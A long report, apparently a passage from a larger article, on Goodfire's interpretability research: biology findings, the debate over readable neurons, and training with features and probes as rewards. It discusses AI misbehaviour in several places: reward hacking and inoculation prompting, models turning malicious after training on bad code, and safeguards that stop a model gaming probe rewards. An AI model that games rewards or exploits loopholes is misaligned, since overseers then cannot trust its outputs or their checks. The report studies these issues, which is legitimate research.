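The signal also appeared in the second group, but with only 25 people, the signal's true strength could be anywhere from almost useless to excellent. The intervals for fragment length and methyl marks overlap considerably, so the apparent advantage of fragment length may be partly luck.

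Fragment length could also reflect something other than the disease, such as how a clinic handled its blood samples, and Goodfire acknowledges this kind of problem. The test on a second group makes such an explanation less likely, since those samples were collected and sequenced separately. Goodfire also tried the classifier on people with and without Parkinson's disease, where it did no better than guessing (0.51). Goodfire suggests that the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's. That may be right, but a classifier that had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would probably fail on the Parkinson's data too.

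### Whether it was the first major finding of its kind

A week or so later, in its February funding announcement, Goodfire called the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The word "major" is premature, since Goodfire wrote in the customer story that the biomarkers could lead to clinical uses "if validated", and that laboratory tests and a full publication were still to come. The research post calls the work an early proof of concept. By July 2026, however, Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a page for prospective customers, repeated the claim and listed the finding as "validated on an independent cohort", which refers to the same 25 people.

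Whether the finding was a "first" is harder to judge. Researchers already used fragment length to detect cancer, and anyone with the blood data could measure it without an AI model. Goodfire says its work is new because nobody had systematically applied this measure to Alzheimer's. Interpretability's contribution was to single out fragment length from thousands of possibilities. Goodfire's research post calls this "hypothesis triage", which seems about right. Goodfire found a promising lead, and whether it counts as a discovery depends on larger studies that were under way when the post appeared.

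### DNA models with Arc Institute and Mayo Clinic

Goodfire's work with Arc Institute began earlier and is far more open. Arc's model Evo 2 learned to predict DNA by training on 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes across all domains of life. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) describes training sparse autoencoders on several layers and focusing on layer 26, which seemed to have the most interesting features. Some features marked the parts of DNA that code for proteins. Others marked the shapes those proteins fold into, or prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as part of the Evo 2 paper, so unlike the Alzheimer's study, it has passed peer review.

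Steering could be more valuable in scientific models than in chatbots. Prompting beat steering in the AxBench comparison, but a model that reads only DNA can't be given instructions in English. But Goodfire had only early results in steering Evo 2, and found it considerably harder than steering a language model. Fine-tuning is another way to control the model. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that researchers used a fine-tuned version of the model to design viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked.

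Because the prophage feature is public, outsiders could test it. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. The feature identified prophages clearly in some genomes but gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for the best conventional tool. The feature's score is respectable because it formed without any labelled examples of prophages, but the conventional tool is the better choice for a biologist who only wants to find them.

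Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, has a financial interest in Goodfire's technology, which Goodfire disclosed when the two announced their collaboration in September 2025. Their main result so far concerns genetic variants, differences in DNA that may cause disease. ClinVar, a public database, lists 4.2 million variants, of which roughly 2 million have an uncertain effect.

Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* (2026) describes a probe on Evo 2's activations that separates harmful from harmless variants with an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants from ClinVar. Other probes estimate which biological functions a variant disrupts, and a language model turns those estimates into a written explanation. Another language model graded explanations of 154 well-studied variants and gave them an average of 3.8 out of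 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the probes' findings.

The accuracy figure can only cover variants whose effects are already known. The uncertain ones, which matter most to patients waiting for a diagnosis, are probably harder to classify. Because people chose what each probe should look for, the method can detect only known biological mechanisms. Goodfire acknowledges this and suggests adding sparse autoencoders to look for new mechanisms.

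### InterPLM, an academic counterpart

In late 2024, more than a year before the Alzheimer's study, two Stanford researchers applied the same main tool to ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) wanted to know what the model represents in general. Prima Mente wanted to know only which signal was behind one valuable prediction.

Simon and Zou used a small version of ESM-2 with six layers of 320 neurons, and trained sparse autoencoders that turned each layer into 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have labelled parts of proteins. The usual F1 score would have undervalued precise features that mark only a small part of a region. One feature marks just two positions in a type of protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never marks the wrong place but covers only 1.1%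 of the region, so its F1 score is about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a region as found if the feature marked any part of it, which raises the score to 1. Goodfire later used the same measure on Evo 2.

Simon and Zou matched features to concepts on 25,000 proteins and checked the matches on another 25,000. Up to 2,548 features in a layer passed both tests, compared with at most 46 neurons. These counts exaggerate the difference because there were 32 times as many features as neurons; 25% of features passed, compared with 14% of neurons. The number of different concepts matched is a better comparison, and it was 143 for features and 15 for neurons. They also scrambled ESM-2's parameters and repeated the process. The scrambled model produced features for individual amino acids but none for the Swiss-Prot concepts, so the original features must reflect something ESM-2 had learned.

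This is far stronger validation than 25 people can provide, but it mostly shows that the method can recover what biologists already know. A few results went slightly further. For example, one feature responded strongly to a protein that lacked the expected Swiss-Prot label, and a second database confirmed that the label was missing. This corrected a record, but biologists learned nothing new from it. Goodfire took on a harder problem, whose answer no database could confirm.

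Simon and Zou released their code and a website for browsing the features. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) did the same for their study of protein models, *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, and also released their trained autoencoders. Academic work has started to produce new leads, though these, like Goodfire's biomarkers, are still candidates. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) identifies previously undescribed parts of small antibodies that may help them withstand heat.

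| Study | What outsiders can get | What they can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, with Prima Mente | A description of the methods and results; no code or patient data appears to be available | The reasoning, but not the numbers |
| Evo 2, with Arc Institute | The model, its code and training data, the layer 26 autoencoder and a feature viewer | Whether a feature works on new genomes |
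| Genetic variants, with Mayo Clinic | A preprint and a free website covering all 4.2 million variants | Individual predictions, as new clinical evidence comes in |
| InterPLM | The code and a feature viewer; ESM-2 and Swiss-Prot are also public | Nearly everything |

Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) announced the release of Evo 2 and its data, and the autoencoder is available as *Sparse Autoencoders for Evo 2*. Others have built on this work, including researchers who trained their own autoencoders on the layer Goodfire had chosen in *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*. Protecting patient records is a good reason to keep medical data private, but not a reason for Goodfire to withhold the code for the simple classifier.

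### Revenue and testable answers

Supporters of commercial interpretability can argue that scientific work pays for methods that safety research also needs. Biology companies may even pay for auditing, which most customers have little reason to buy. A drug developer loses months in the laboratory if its model has learned a flaw in the data, so it wants to find such flaws early. Goodfire offers to check whether a model's predictions depend on real biology or on flaws in the data. A safety auditor would run a similar check on a chatbot that seems honest.

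There is little evidence of revenue. None of the announcements about Prima Mente, Arc or Mayo gives a fee. Goodfire advertised for a *Forward Deployed Research Scientist, Life Sciences* to work directly with customers on biological models, which suggests that it expects continued demand.

There is better evidence that biology is a good place to test interpretability methods. Researchers can compare a feature with decades of expert labels, or run it on 80 genomes and count its mistakes. They have no comparable database of cases in which a language model intended to deceive someone.

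The Alzheimer's study also exposed a weakness of sparse autoencoders, which had split a single quantity, fragment length, into several features. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath connects this to language models. A model may arrange related concepts, such as the days of the week, along a curve, and an autoencoder picks out separate sections of it. A developer who wants to change how the model handles every day of the week gains little from adjusting only "Monday". McGrath thinks researchers need to find the whole curve and that this is important for intentional design.

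This is an example of biology informing work on other models, although it comes from a founder of the company. It doesn't show that a method proven on DNA will also detect deception. Anyone can measure a fragment's length without looking inside the model, but an auditor looking for hidden intentions has no such independent measurement.

### The argument about diverted talent

The opposing argument is that few people can do this research, and working on genetic variants leaves them less time to work on the dangers of advanced AI. Author lists partly support this. All seven Goodfire researchers credited on the Alzheimer's study also worked on the Mayo study, so biology has taken up the time of a fairly stable group. Goodfire's three founders, including McGrath, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind, were all authors of the company's first report on Evo 2. Universities supply researchers too.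 Elana Simon, the lead author of InterPLM, later co-wrote a Goodfire study of how Evo 2 represents evolution.

But these people were diverted only if they would otherwise have worked on safety. Simon was already studying proteins on a National Science Foundation fellowship, and Zou had funding from CZ Biohub, a biomedical research organisation. That money was unlikely to go to AI safety, and it brought new people into interpretability. Goodfire's job advertisement also seeks specialists in biology. Nobody appears to have asked researchers what they would have done instead, or counted how many have moved from safety to science.

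Goodfire's founders are the clearest case of diversion, since they set out to work on safety and their time is limited. But how much safety work is lost depends on whether Goodfire could have raised as much money without the scientific work. Goodfire announced the Alzheimer's result together with the $150 million it raised, but it has not said how much the result influenced investors, or how its staff divide their time between biology and safety.

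## Goodfire's essay on readable neurons and its reception

Goodfire's most widely discussed claim is that researchers can understand most neurons in modern language models without untangling them first. Nick Cammarata argued this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay published on the company's website on October 15, 2026. No journal or conference had reviewed the essay, and Cammarata labelled it "an informal research essay and working hypothesis", but it spread quickly. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire published a detailed companion study on November 10.

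### What Cammarata means by "clean"

If superposition puts unrelated concepts on the same neuron, many other groupings of concepts would have worked almost as well, so researchers can learn almost nothing from the grouping. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders for this reason. Cammarata used to accept this reasoning but now rejects it.

Cammarata calls neurons "clean" because he thinks the things each one responds to belong together for reasons people can follow, even when there are several of them. He thinks that most apparent mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and then extends to related things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would find two triggers that seem unrelated.

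Even if this is right, it doesn't rule out superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a network with two neurons stores "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). Both neurons help represent both concepts, but the network doesn't need superposition because it has as many neurons as concepts. Conversely, every neuron could clearly respond to one concept while faint activity across hundreds of them represents an additional one.

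### The neuron for cats and cars

Neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, is in Inception v1, a 2014 image classifier that early interpretability researchers used as their standard test subject. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the neuron's original description, which also lists cat legs.

Such descriptions relied partly on feature visualisation, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts an artificial image to raise a neuron's activation as far as possible. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026) that Cammarata distrusts these images because the algorithm takes shortcuts. Inception's training photographs included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the artificial images even when they had little to do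 with the neuron's function.

Cammarata's team constrained the algorithm to stay close to the way real images activate the neuron. They also looked at what lowers the activation most, not just what raises it. They concluded that 4e:55 detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a flame, the front of a car and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat raise its activation, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it.

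A toy version of the neuron shows how this could look like a mixture of cats and cars. Score each image from 0 to 1 for V shapes (*V*) and for roundness (*R*), and let the activation be 5*V* − 4*R*:

| Image | *V* | *R* | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with a pointed face | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Front of a car | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Flame | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Cat with a round face | 0.3 | 0.8 | −1.7 |
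| Ball | 0.0 | 1.0 | −4.0 |

A researcher who saw only the first two rows would label the neuron "cats and cars". The other rows favour the V shape, because an arbitrary combination of cats and cars would not explain why the neuron responds to flames or why it responds so differently to the two cats.

The real images are good evidence against an arbitrary mixture. But V shapes are common, and people who choose a label after looking at the images can make it fit many different images. In a stricter test, researchers would fix the label first, have people score new images for V shapes without seeing the activations, and then check how well the scores predict the activations.

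Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, which they interpreted as the network storing the car feature there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later layer retrieves that combination. Leiphone explains that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, as cars often do. Cammarata says this is the only such circuit he has ever seen, and that he knows of no other published example.

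### Retraining the image model

Two reinterpreted examples can't show that superposition is rare, so Cammarata also trained new versions of Inception. Researchers had considered only about 5% of the neurons in its last layer readable, according to Leiphone. Cammarata puts the share at 99–100% when the network has the same size and training data but uses later improvements in network design. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found their neurons readable at every size. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds of car.

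In the most severe test, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. One of the ten neurons covered curves and rings, which ten detectors for different angles had covered before, and two covered round shapes. If networks resort to superposition when they run short of neurons, these ten should have been heavily mixed. According to the researcher David Africa's summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons that were already there.

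This is evidence against superposition in that layer. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent a vastly larger number of rare concepts, because rarity makes superposition worthwhile. Researchers have shown in toy networks that superposition can arise in training when concepts are rare enough. Leiphone nevertheless put the 99% in its headline as if it applied to AI in general.

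### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata's main figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model. A neuron in such a model calculates two numbers from its input, a gate *g* and a second value *u*, and combines them into its activation

*a* = *u* × *g* / (1 + *e*^(−*g*))

The fraction is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, and close to zero when *g* is large and negative. With *g* = 4, the activation is 7.9 when *u* = 2 and −7.9 when *u* = −2. With *g* = −4 and *u* = 2, it is only −0.1. The neuron adds *a* times a fixed pattern to the model's running activations, so it can strongly add or subtract that pattern. Cammarata assesses these two "poles" separately.

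He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The model, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" have all changed since his OpenAI project's 2023 figure of under 2%, so it is unclear from the two figures how much of the improvement is in the networks themselves.

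The 90% also depends on the activation threshold the auditor chooses. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on passages about the Titanic, 3 on other sea voyages and 2 on steam engines. An auditor who ignores everything below 5 finds one job, and an auditor who counts everything above 1 finds three. Cammarata explains this problem in a long note, and adds that he doesn't think a single score is important. He removed the number from a draft, but early readers "felt unanchored" without one.

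Even on his figures, more than 65,000 poles in Qwen3-32B lack tidy explanations. That is 2% of the model's roughly 3.3 million poles, which come from about 1.6 million neurons. An auditor looking for a rare, dangerous mechanism could not assume that it lies among the poles with tidy explanations.

### The companion study

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata and McGrath, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. They tested three requirements for neurons to be useful units: that a few strong activations account for most of the effect, that each neuron has few roles, and that a short description can predict a neuron's behaviour.

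For the first, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. The weakest neurons differ from one input to the next, so this doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are useless. A neuron that matters in a sentence about Colorado may be barely active in one about chess. The result is good evidence that the model depends mainly on a small number of strong activations at any moment. By itself, it doesn't show that those activations are readable, because a neuron could fire rarely but strongly for several unrelated reasons.

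It is also harder than it looks to say whether 2.9% is small. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this point about sparse autoencoders, arguing that researchers should convert a rise in loss into the computing power it would take to undo it. Suppose that a model's loss is

*L* = 1.7 + 0.3 × *C*^(−0.15)

where *C* is the computing power used in training as a share of the original amount, and 1.7 is the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. At *C* = 1 the loss is 2.0. A rise of 2.9% takes it to 2.058, which is what a model trained with about 31% of the computing power would score. Other constants would give a different answer, and Neel Nanda replied to Bushnaq that finding the right curve for a real model is difficult. Tigges and colleagues also discuss how to restore the model's reasoning after pruning, so the average loss apparently hides greater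 damage to harder tasks.

For the second test, they traced which other parts of the model drive each neuron and which parts use its output, then grouped the times it fired into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Modes are a better basis for counting a neuron's jobs than a person's sense of which topics belong together. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", which is more cautious than the essay's title.

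For the third, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each, which a second model used without access to the activations:

- It could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. This is an easy comparison, because a vague description such as "legal writing" would often be enough. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand and the errors are equal in both directions, only about 2% of the passages the judge picks out would be real cases.
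- It could simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values back into the model repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that any simulation could repair in that test. This is the most demanding of the three results, since it depends on how much the neuron fires as well as when. It doesn't cover weak activations.
- It could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore capture what drives a neuron to its extreme, though the extremes of 4e:55 are what misled researchers in the first place.

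### What the critics said

MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and reported objections from several researchers. On October 19, the website Newsroom America summarised the magazine's report in *Media Monitor* (2026). Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of AxBench, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

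Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that he also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't conflict, because they refer to different things. Cammarata is counting neurons whose main function a person can name. Hilton is talking about understanding the model, which includes how millions of neurons combine to produce an answer. Somebody could name the function of every neuron involved in a chess move without knowing why the model chose that move. There is no agreed way to measure understanding in this sense, so Hilton's 0.01% is a judgement.

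Nanda's objection is the hardest to answer. Leiphone gives an example of recursive generalisation in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, then to round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Each step makes sense, but such steps can connect almost any two things. If this neuron counts as readable, it is hard to imagine one that wouldn't. Cammarata's best defence is that he can watch neurons grow during training and check whether the steps happened in that order. That would explain how the neuron developed, but it would not help an auditor who sees it fire and has to decide whether the model is representing flowers or broccoli.

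Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he says that the result is not a full solution and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter. He also thinks the result offers hope to a safety community that has little optimism.

The most useful response came from two researchers at Anthropic, one of them there on a fellowship. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer. The two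 triggers seem unrelated, but the neuron's effect is the same. An existing automatic description of the neuron, based on its triggers, doesn't mention John.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) bears on Potts's complaint that readable neurons solve nothing. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. Using neurons saves the work of training a dictionary or collecting labels, but ordinary probes are usually better detectors where labels exist.

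### How the choice of text affects the result

Any count of a neuron's functions depends on the texts that researchers show the model. The LessWrong contributor testingthewaters (2026) made this the main objection to Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, four days after the companion study appeared. The contributor praised the work as careful but asked which prompts and documents the results came from.

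Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study which found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. A neuron in the companion study illustrates how this could happen. It usually responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Suppose that tornadoes account for one in 200 of its strong activations in general web text. A researcher who examines 50 of them has a 78% chance of seeing no tornadoes, and would then call it a Colorado neuron. In a collection of weather reports, where the share might be one in five, the same researcher would almost certainly notice both modes.

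Cammarata's own account of Inception supports this point, since he partly blames a training set full of dogs for the wrong label on the "dog" neurons. The same argument applies to his audit, because a neuron that looks clean on ordinary text may do something else on unusual text.

The unusual cases matter most for safety, because researchers took up this work partly to anticipate behaviour that nobody had seen in testing. The post lists harder material to try:

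- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words and phrases
- "glitch tokens", rare strings that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and the documents developers use to shape a model's character
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The essay also proposes that an explanation should tell a researcher more than reading the prompt would. "This neuron detects Colorado" fails this standard when the prompt mentions Denver, but "This neuron fires when the model treats the conversation as a test" could pass.

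The post also raises doubt about whether the findings apply to frontier labs' closed models, whose designs are secret. Leiphone reports that Cammarata expects his approach to carry over to new designs, and says that better models tend to be easier to interpret. Only the labs can check whether this holds for their own models.

### Publishing on a website and publishing at a conference

Arora and colleagues argued before Goodfire that neurons are better than their reputation, in a paper they presented earlier in 2026 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Other researchers can repeat their comparison of neurons with sparse autoencoders and might overturn it. The claim that neurons are "already clean" is much harder to test, because it depends on what counts as clean.

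The conference chose that paper's reviewers, who could reject it. Cammarata mentions early reviewers of the essay, but they could not reject it, and the one request of theirs that he describes made the essay easier to quote. A conference reviewer might have wanted the threshold for "one job" fixed in advance, or a second group to repeat the audit without knowing the first group's answers.

Outsiders can examine Goodfire's retrained image model in an online viewer, browse the companion study's atlas of neurons, and download the Qwen models. A group with enough processors could repeat much of the work on texts of its own choice. It would struggle to check the essay's claim about models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, because the largest model on the public NDIF service in June 2026 had 671 billion. AxBench, which also appeared at ICML, is easier to rerun, but conference review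 doesn't guarantee better materials.

The essay drew criticism far faster than conference review would have allowed. Potts and Hilton objected publicly within four days, while Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues waited about nine months between posting their NNsight paper and presenting the reviewed version. But academics can get early criticism too, because they also post papers before review. The first objections to the essay were short verdicts, and Shone and Dunlap's experiments appeared 39 days after it, when most of the news coverage was over.

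MIT Technology Review spoke to Cammarata for its report, which *Media Monitor* summarised. Newsroom America then based a second article on that summary. All three articles included the objections, but the thresholds behind the 90% figure had been dropped by the last one.

Frontier labs publish in much the same way. Shone and Dunlap's articles are on Anthropic's website, as is *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 study that did much to popularize sparse autoencoders. So the orthodoxy that Cammarata attacks also came in good part from research that a company published itself. Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire, so it is not a disinterested judge of Goodfire's research.

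Goodfire has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because its services are worth more if the inside of a model is easy to read. But the essay also casts doubt on Ember, a product Goodfire used to sell, because Ember was built around sparse autoencoders. Goodfire's interest in the result is a reason for an independent audit of the neurons, in which people outside the company choose the texts and define "one job".

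## Using interpretability during training

If a model's internals are as readable as Cammarata thinks, researchers could watch what the model is learning during training and change what it learns. Goodfire calls this intentional design. Tom McGrath set out the idea in February 2026 in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, and the company demonstrated part of it the same month by training a model to hallucinate less. Intentional design is the most disputed part of Goodfire's research, because many safety researchers want to keep interpretability out of training. They hope to use it as a held-out test, one that training has not influenced.

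### What intentional design means

McGrath complains that developers train models by guessing and checking. They choose the data and rewards, train the model, evaluate it and adjust their choices for the next run. This is like setting a boiler in the morning and checking the temperature at night, whereas a thermostat does better by continually measuring and correcting. McGrath wants developers to use interpretability to see what each piece of training data would change in the model, so that they can reject the change before it happens.

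Developers might want to refuse some of what a model would learn from its training data, because models learn more from data than anyone intends. In one series of experiments, models trained on bad code or bad medical advice became malicious in general. Developers usually try to counteract these unintended lessons with large, varied datasets, but they have to guess in advance what the model will learn by accident. In reinforcement learning, they can't read the data beforehand because the model generates it by acting.

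McGrath also hopes to train models with feedback in ordinary language. A reward is a single number, so a model needs many examples to learn which behavior is being rewarded, whereas a person can name the behavior to change, as in "stop talking like a pirate". Nobody could review every update in a large training run, so McGrath imagines a language model doing it, guided by a written constitution. Anthropic's Constitutional AI already uses written principles to judge a model's answers. In McGrath's proposal, the reviewing model would use its principles to decide what the model being trained may learn from each example.

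He expects most of the early benefit in post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text, because the model has formed most of its concepts by then. The model would still learn from data, and the developer would choose which of the things it could learn from that data it does learn, so he rejects the idea that this amounts to writing networks by hand.

### Splitting a training update into features

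A developer has to see the lessons before choosing among them. During training, software computes gradients for the model's parameters and for its activations at every token. A gradient shows how the model's error would change if each of these numbers rose slightly. Training lowers the error, so it pushes the activations in the direction opposite to their gradient, and this section calls that push *g*.

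Goodfire's essay uses a sparse autoencoder to split the push into features. For each feature, the method takes the inner product of the feature's direction *d* with the push, which is large when the two point the same way. It multiplies the result by the feature's activation *f* at that token, then averages over all *T* tokens in the text:

score = (1/*T*) × Σ *f* × (*d* · *g*)

(The essay uses the gradient itself. Reversing its sign, as here, makes a positive score mean that training strengthens the feature.)

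McGrath's example is a text in which the model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Take "Arr, 7 and 5 be 12", and a toy model with two activations per token. The arithmetic feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the pirate feature (0.8, −0.6). At "Arr", training pushes the activations by (1.0, −0.5). The inner product with the pirate direction is 0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.6) × (−0.5) = 1.1, and the pirate feature's activation is 3, so this token contributes 3.3. To keep the sum short, count only three tokens:

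| Token | Push *g* | Arithmetic: *f* × (*d* · *g*) | Pirate speech: *f* × (*d* · *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arr" | (1.0, −0.5) | 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 3 × 1.1 = 3.3 |
| "be" | (0.5, 0) | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |
| "12" | (0.5, 1.0) | 3 × 1.1 = 3.3 | 0 × (−0.2) = 0 |
| Average | | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Training on the text strengthens features for piracy slightly more than features for arithmetic. When Goodfire did this with a real model, the strengthened features also included "encouraging and positive language" and phrases beginning with "So", both quirks of that text.

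Suppose the developer wants the model to learn only the arithmetic. McGrath reports that subtracting the pirate part of every push doesn't work. At "Arr" the subtraction would leave (0.12, 0.16), which points exactly along the arithmetic direction. But training on the text still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns it another way, for example in a later layer that the edit doesn't reach. He calls this approach "fighting" gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and thinks it will always fail.

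The alternative is to change what the model needs to learn. McGrath's favourite example in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution is inoculation prompting, which other researchers developed to deal with reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by exploiting a loophole. During training, the developer tells the model that exploiting loopholes is fine. A model that exploits one is therefore following instructions, so it doesn't learn to ignore them. In the toy example, the developer would add "Answer like a pirate" to the prompt. The instruction would account for the pirate words, so the model would only need to learn the arithmetic. Preventative steering has a similar effect by adding the unwanted pattern to the activations during training. Inoculation prompting applies the same instruction whatever the data contains. McGrath wants to combine this kind of control with the feature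 scores, so that the correction depends on each example.

McGrath calls the method "somewhat hacky". The scores describe only one small training step, but training takes thousands, and a feature's meaning may drift as training proceeds. The scores also cover only what the dictionary contains, so a developer who filters updates by named features would let through any part of an update that those features don't capture.

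McGrath writes that algorithms exist for selecting some lessons and leaving others, but the essay lists only other researchers' methods as inspiration. In the interview he gave a commercial reason for saying so little. He also said that research with large benefits may turn out to be dangerous, and that a company that has published everything except the last step has no "line of retreat". Conjecture used similar reasoning in 2022, and outsiders find it as hard now as they did then to tell caution from trade secrecy.

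### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire published its first demonstration in much more detail. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters, to correct its own false statements. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code because a program can easily check the answer. Checking the facts in a biography requires a person, or a large model with a search engine. Prasad and colleagues did this checking once, trained probes on the results, and used the probes' outputs as rewards.

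The questions came from LongFact++, a dataset of about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemma wrote up to four answers to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, extracted about 5 million checkable claims from them and looked each one up on the web twice. It found support for 65% of the claims and none for 23%. The rest were unclear. Training then worked like this:

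1. Gemma writes an answer. One probe picks out the factual claims, and another estimates the chance that each is a hallucination.
2. If the chance is 70% or more, Gemma gets the claim back and has to keep it, correct it or retract it.
3. A third probe grades corrections and a fourth grades retractions. Both read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the highly graded repairs more likely.

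The main safeguard is the frozen copy of Gemma, whose parameters never change. The Gemma in training receives only a score from this copy, and it can raise that score only by writing different text, because changes to its own activations have no effect on the copy.

Other scoring rules kept the repairs useful. A garbled repair scored −0.2 and a vague one scored zero. A good correction could score up to 0.95 but a retraction at most 0.65, because retracting is easier and Gemma might otherwise have retracted everything. Gemma had much room for improvement, as only 15% of its attempted corrections in the original data had fixed the error.

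On 999 prompts held out for testing, the whole system cut hallucinations by 58%. The detailed results of Prasad and colleagues, averaged over three runs, show where the reduction came from:

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 |
| Trained Gemma on its own | 15.8 |
| Trained Gemma, with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| After subtracting the 3.1 claims it repaired and adding the 0.9 true claims it spoiled | 7.4 |

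The trained model on its own therefore hallucinates only 10% less. Goodfire's claim to have halved a model's hallucinations refers to the model running with the probes attached, drafting 32 versions of each repair and using the probes to choose one. Most of the reduction, 35 points, comes from placing repairs in the text while Gemma is still writing. After Gemma corrects a date, for example, it doesn't build on the wrong one, and having its corrections in the text also seems to reduce further errors.

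The baselines show how much the training added:

| System | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma with the probes and inserted repairs | 31% |
| Gemma after fine-tuning on graded repairs, same set-up | 39% |
| Gemma trained with probe rewards, repairs recorded but not inserted | 31% |
| Gemma trained with probe rewards, repairs inserted, one draft each | 57% |
| The same with 32 drafts each | 58% |

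Training with probe rewards clearly beat fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning figure comes from a single run. Nobody trained Gemma with Gemini's own verdicts as the reward, which would have been the most informative comparison. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the web searches alone would have cost $344,000 for the first 300 steps, against $3,800 for the probes. The experiment therefore shows that the probes are cheap and useful, but not how much performance is lost by using them instead of Gemini, which they imitate.

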